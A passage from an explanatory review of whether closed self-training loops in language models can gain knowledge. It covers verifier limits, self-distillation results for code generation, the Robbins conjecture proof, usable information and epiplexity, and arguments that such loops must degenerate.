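These curves fit ten rounds of training well, which supports the claim that the loop levels off. Accuracy rose too. On the training questions, Phi-4-mini went from 30% to 45% in competition mathematics and from 73% to 89% in school mathematics. But S and V measure the model's confidence, and a model becoming surer of wrong answers could follow the same curves, so the fit does not support the claim that the loop levels off at correct answers.

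A fixed judge may also become less useful as the answers improve. In *A Theory of LLM Information Susceptibility*, Song and Zhu (2026) propose that once a search has plenty of computing power, passing its results through a fixed language model can't increase the benefit of adding more computing power. On competition mathematics, a model that selected among candidate answers could beat a majority vote when there were five or fewer candidates. From about 12 candidates on, when the vote's accuracy rose, the accuracy of the model's selections rose by less. Scaling up the selecting model together with the model that wrote the answers could avoid this limit.

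Song and Zhu support their hypothesis with the data processing inequality but acknowledge that this isn't a proof. The inequality limits how much information the selected answers can contain, but not how fast their quality can rise. A process that starts far behind can improve faster than one that starts ahead. Their experiments also involve no retraining. Still, the pattern resembles what happens in self-training when the verifier stays the same while the generator's remaining mistakes become harder to detect.

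### Better code from unchecked samples

Self-training can bring out some of a model's hidden ability without any judging of whether its answers are correct. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled one solution from a model for each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained the same model on those solutions. They removed empty answers and one-line stubs but never ran the code. The table shows scores on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems.

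| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 → 55.3% | 53.5 → 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 → 41.5% | 41.0 → 56.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 → 74.4% | 86.1 → 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 → 16.2% | 23.0 → 24.0% |

Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, but the model assigns a little probability to many wrong ones. At a "fork", several tokens can begin workable approaches. A low sampling temperature makes errors less likely at locks but reduces variety at forks, and a high temperature does the opposite.

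Suppose the right token at a lock has a probability of 90%, and 100 wrong ones have 0.1% each. At a fork, two good tokens have 50% and 30%, and 200 useless ones have 0.1% each. Raising the temperature to 2 would cut the right token's probability at the lock to 23%. Now suppose the training samples are drawn from only the most probable tokens needed to reach a total of 80%. That leaves just the right token at the lock and the two good ones at the fork. A model that learns this perfectly can run at temperature 2 without risking a wrong token at the lock, while the two good tokens at the fork get 56% and 44%. Training has changed the two positions in different ways, which no single temperature setting could do. In the experiment itself, varying only the temperature of the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct produced scores between 41.3% and 43.5%.

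The researchers also trained on samples so random that about 62% contained no usable code. The score still rose to 48.1%, the best result from many settings, though similar settings came within a point or two. The model can hardly have learned correct programming from this material, so the gain must come mostly from reshaping its token probabilities.

This was a single round, so it doesn't show what repeated rounds would do. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that training on unfiltered answers can make a model worse, and that stricter self-checking can improve the data. Gains can accumulate over rounds with an outside check. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, each round added to the gains of the last, and a strict launch test with a sampling budget of 8 beat a looser test with a budget of 32.

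### Proofs without new data

Mathematics is a harder case for the claim that a closed loop can't gain knowledge. In 1996 EQP, a theorem-proving program by William McCune, proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for about 60 years. The conjecture was that commutativity, associativity and one further equation, proposed by Herbert Robbins, are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". McCune reported in *Solution of the Robbins Problem* (1997) that the successful search took about eight days.

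EQP's proof is evidence that reasoning can establish something nobody knew without new observations of the world. EQP found it by searching, without any retraining, so the proof isn't evidence about self-training in particular. Loops such as AlphaProof combine reasoning of this kind with retraining.

The data processing inequality doesn't rule out a closed loop gaining knowledge by proving a conjecture. A theorem is true in every possible world, so information theory assigns it no uncertainty, and any model has zero bits of information about it both before and after the proof. This measure assumes a reasoner who already knows everything that follows from the axioms.

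Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) drop that assumption in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They measure how much X helps an observer predict Y when the observer is limited to a certain set of prediction methods. They define usable information as the lowest average surprise the observer can achieve without X, minus the lowest achievable with X. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the actual value of Y.

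Suppose an encrypted message says "yes" or "no" with equal probability. An observer who can't break the code has an average surprise of 1 bit about the answer with or without the message, so the message contains no usable information for them. After decryption the surprise is zero, so the usable information is 1 bit. The ordinary mutual information, which assumes unlimited computing power, is 1 bit throughout. Xu and colleagues conclude that computation can create usable information and that their measure violates the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) instead describes processing as making existing information easier to use, which violates nothing. Both are right, because the first claim is about usable information and the second is about mutual information.

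In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) define epiplexity as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can learn from data, excluding what looks random to that observer. For example, AlphaZero started with short rules and a short training algorithm and produced a large network that encodes a lot of strategy. By standard measures of information, it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the algorithm already determine the result. But for an observer that can't run the whole computation, the network contains a great deal of learnable structure.

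However, an elaborate false theory could also have a lot of structure, and therefore high epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task. For a closed loop to gain mathematical knowledge, it must reject invalid steps more readily than valid ones. Lean does this almost perfectly, but a model that checks its own proofs is limited by how well it can judge them.

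A model can also deduce some facts about the world. If it has learned two people's birth dates, it can work out who is older, even if no one has ever compared them in writing. It can't work out how the unseen coin landed, because nothing it has learned implies the answer.

### Must a closed loop degenerate?

Some researchers make the stronger claim that a closed loop must get worse. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, argues that if the share of outside signal in the training data falls toward zero, variety declines because finite samples lose rare outputs, and the model drifts from the truth because small errors add up. Zenil applies this to predictions of an AI "singularity", on the grounds that they involve systems that improve themselves with less and less outside input.

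The theorems cover loops that train a model to reproduce its own output. Zenil excludes loops with fixed axioms or an independent verifier, so AlphaZero and proof search aren't counterexamples. Within its scope, the first result agrees with the experiments on unfiltered retraining.

Even there, a vanishing share of outside signal isn't enough to cause unlimited drift. The argument also depends on every round adding new errors of about the same size. Bakshi and Chakraborty showed that growing the sample size from round to round can keep the error near its initial value without fresh data, though the loop doesn't improve. With a little fresh data, the error can go to zero even as the fresh share shrinks toward zero.

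Zenil also argues that a learned verifier would suffer the same collapse. That can happen if the verifier keeps retraining on the loop's output. If the verifier is frozen, the loop can converge to a stable endpoint that the verifier favors, even if that endpoint is false, as in Yi and colleagues' regression model.

The argument that autonomy leads to collapse is even weaker. Zenil's definition of outside signal includes feedback from the environment, so a system that ran its own experiments could receive plenty of it without human involvement.

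As a remedy, Zenil proposes that models search for short programs that would generate their data. After seeing 2, 4, 6, 8, such a model would infer the rule for even numbers and recover the missing 10 and 12. Zenil says this preference for simplicity escapes the data processing inequality by adding information from outside. But the inequality still holds, because the preference is the same whatever the facts are, so the model still depends on the world only through its data. The preference can help a model make much better use of its data when the world is simple, but it doesn't help with the coin.
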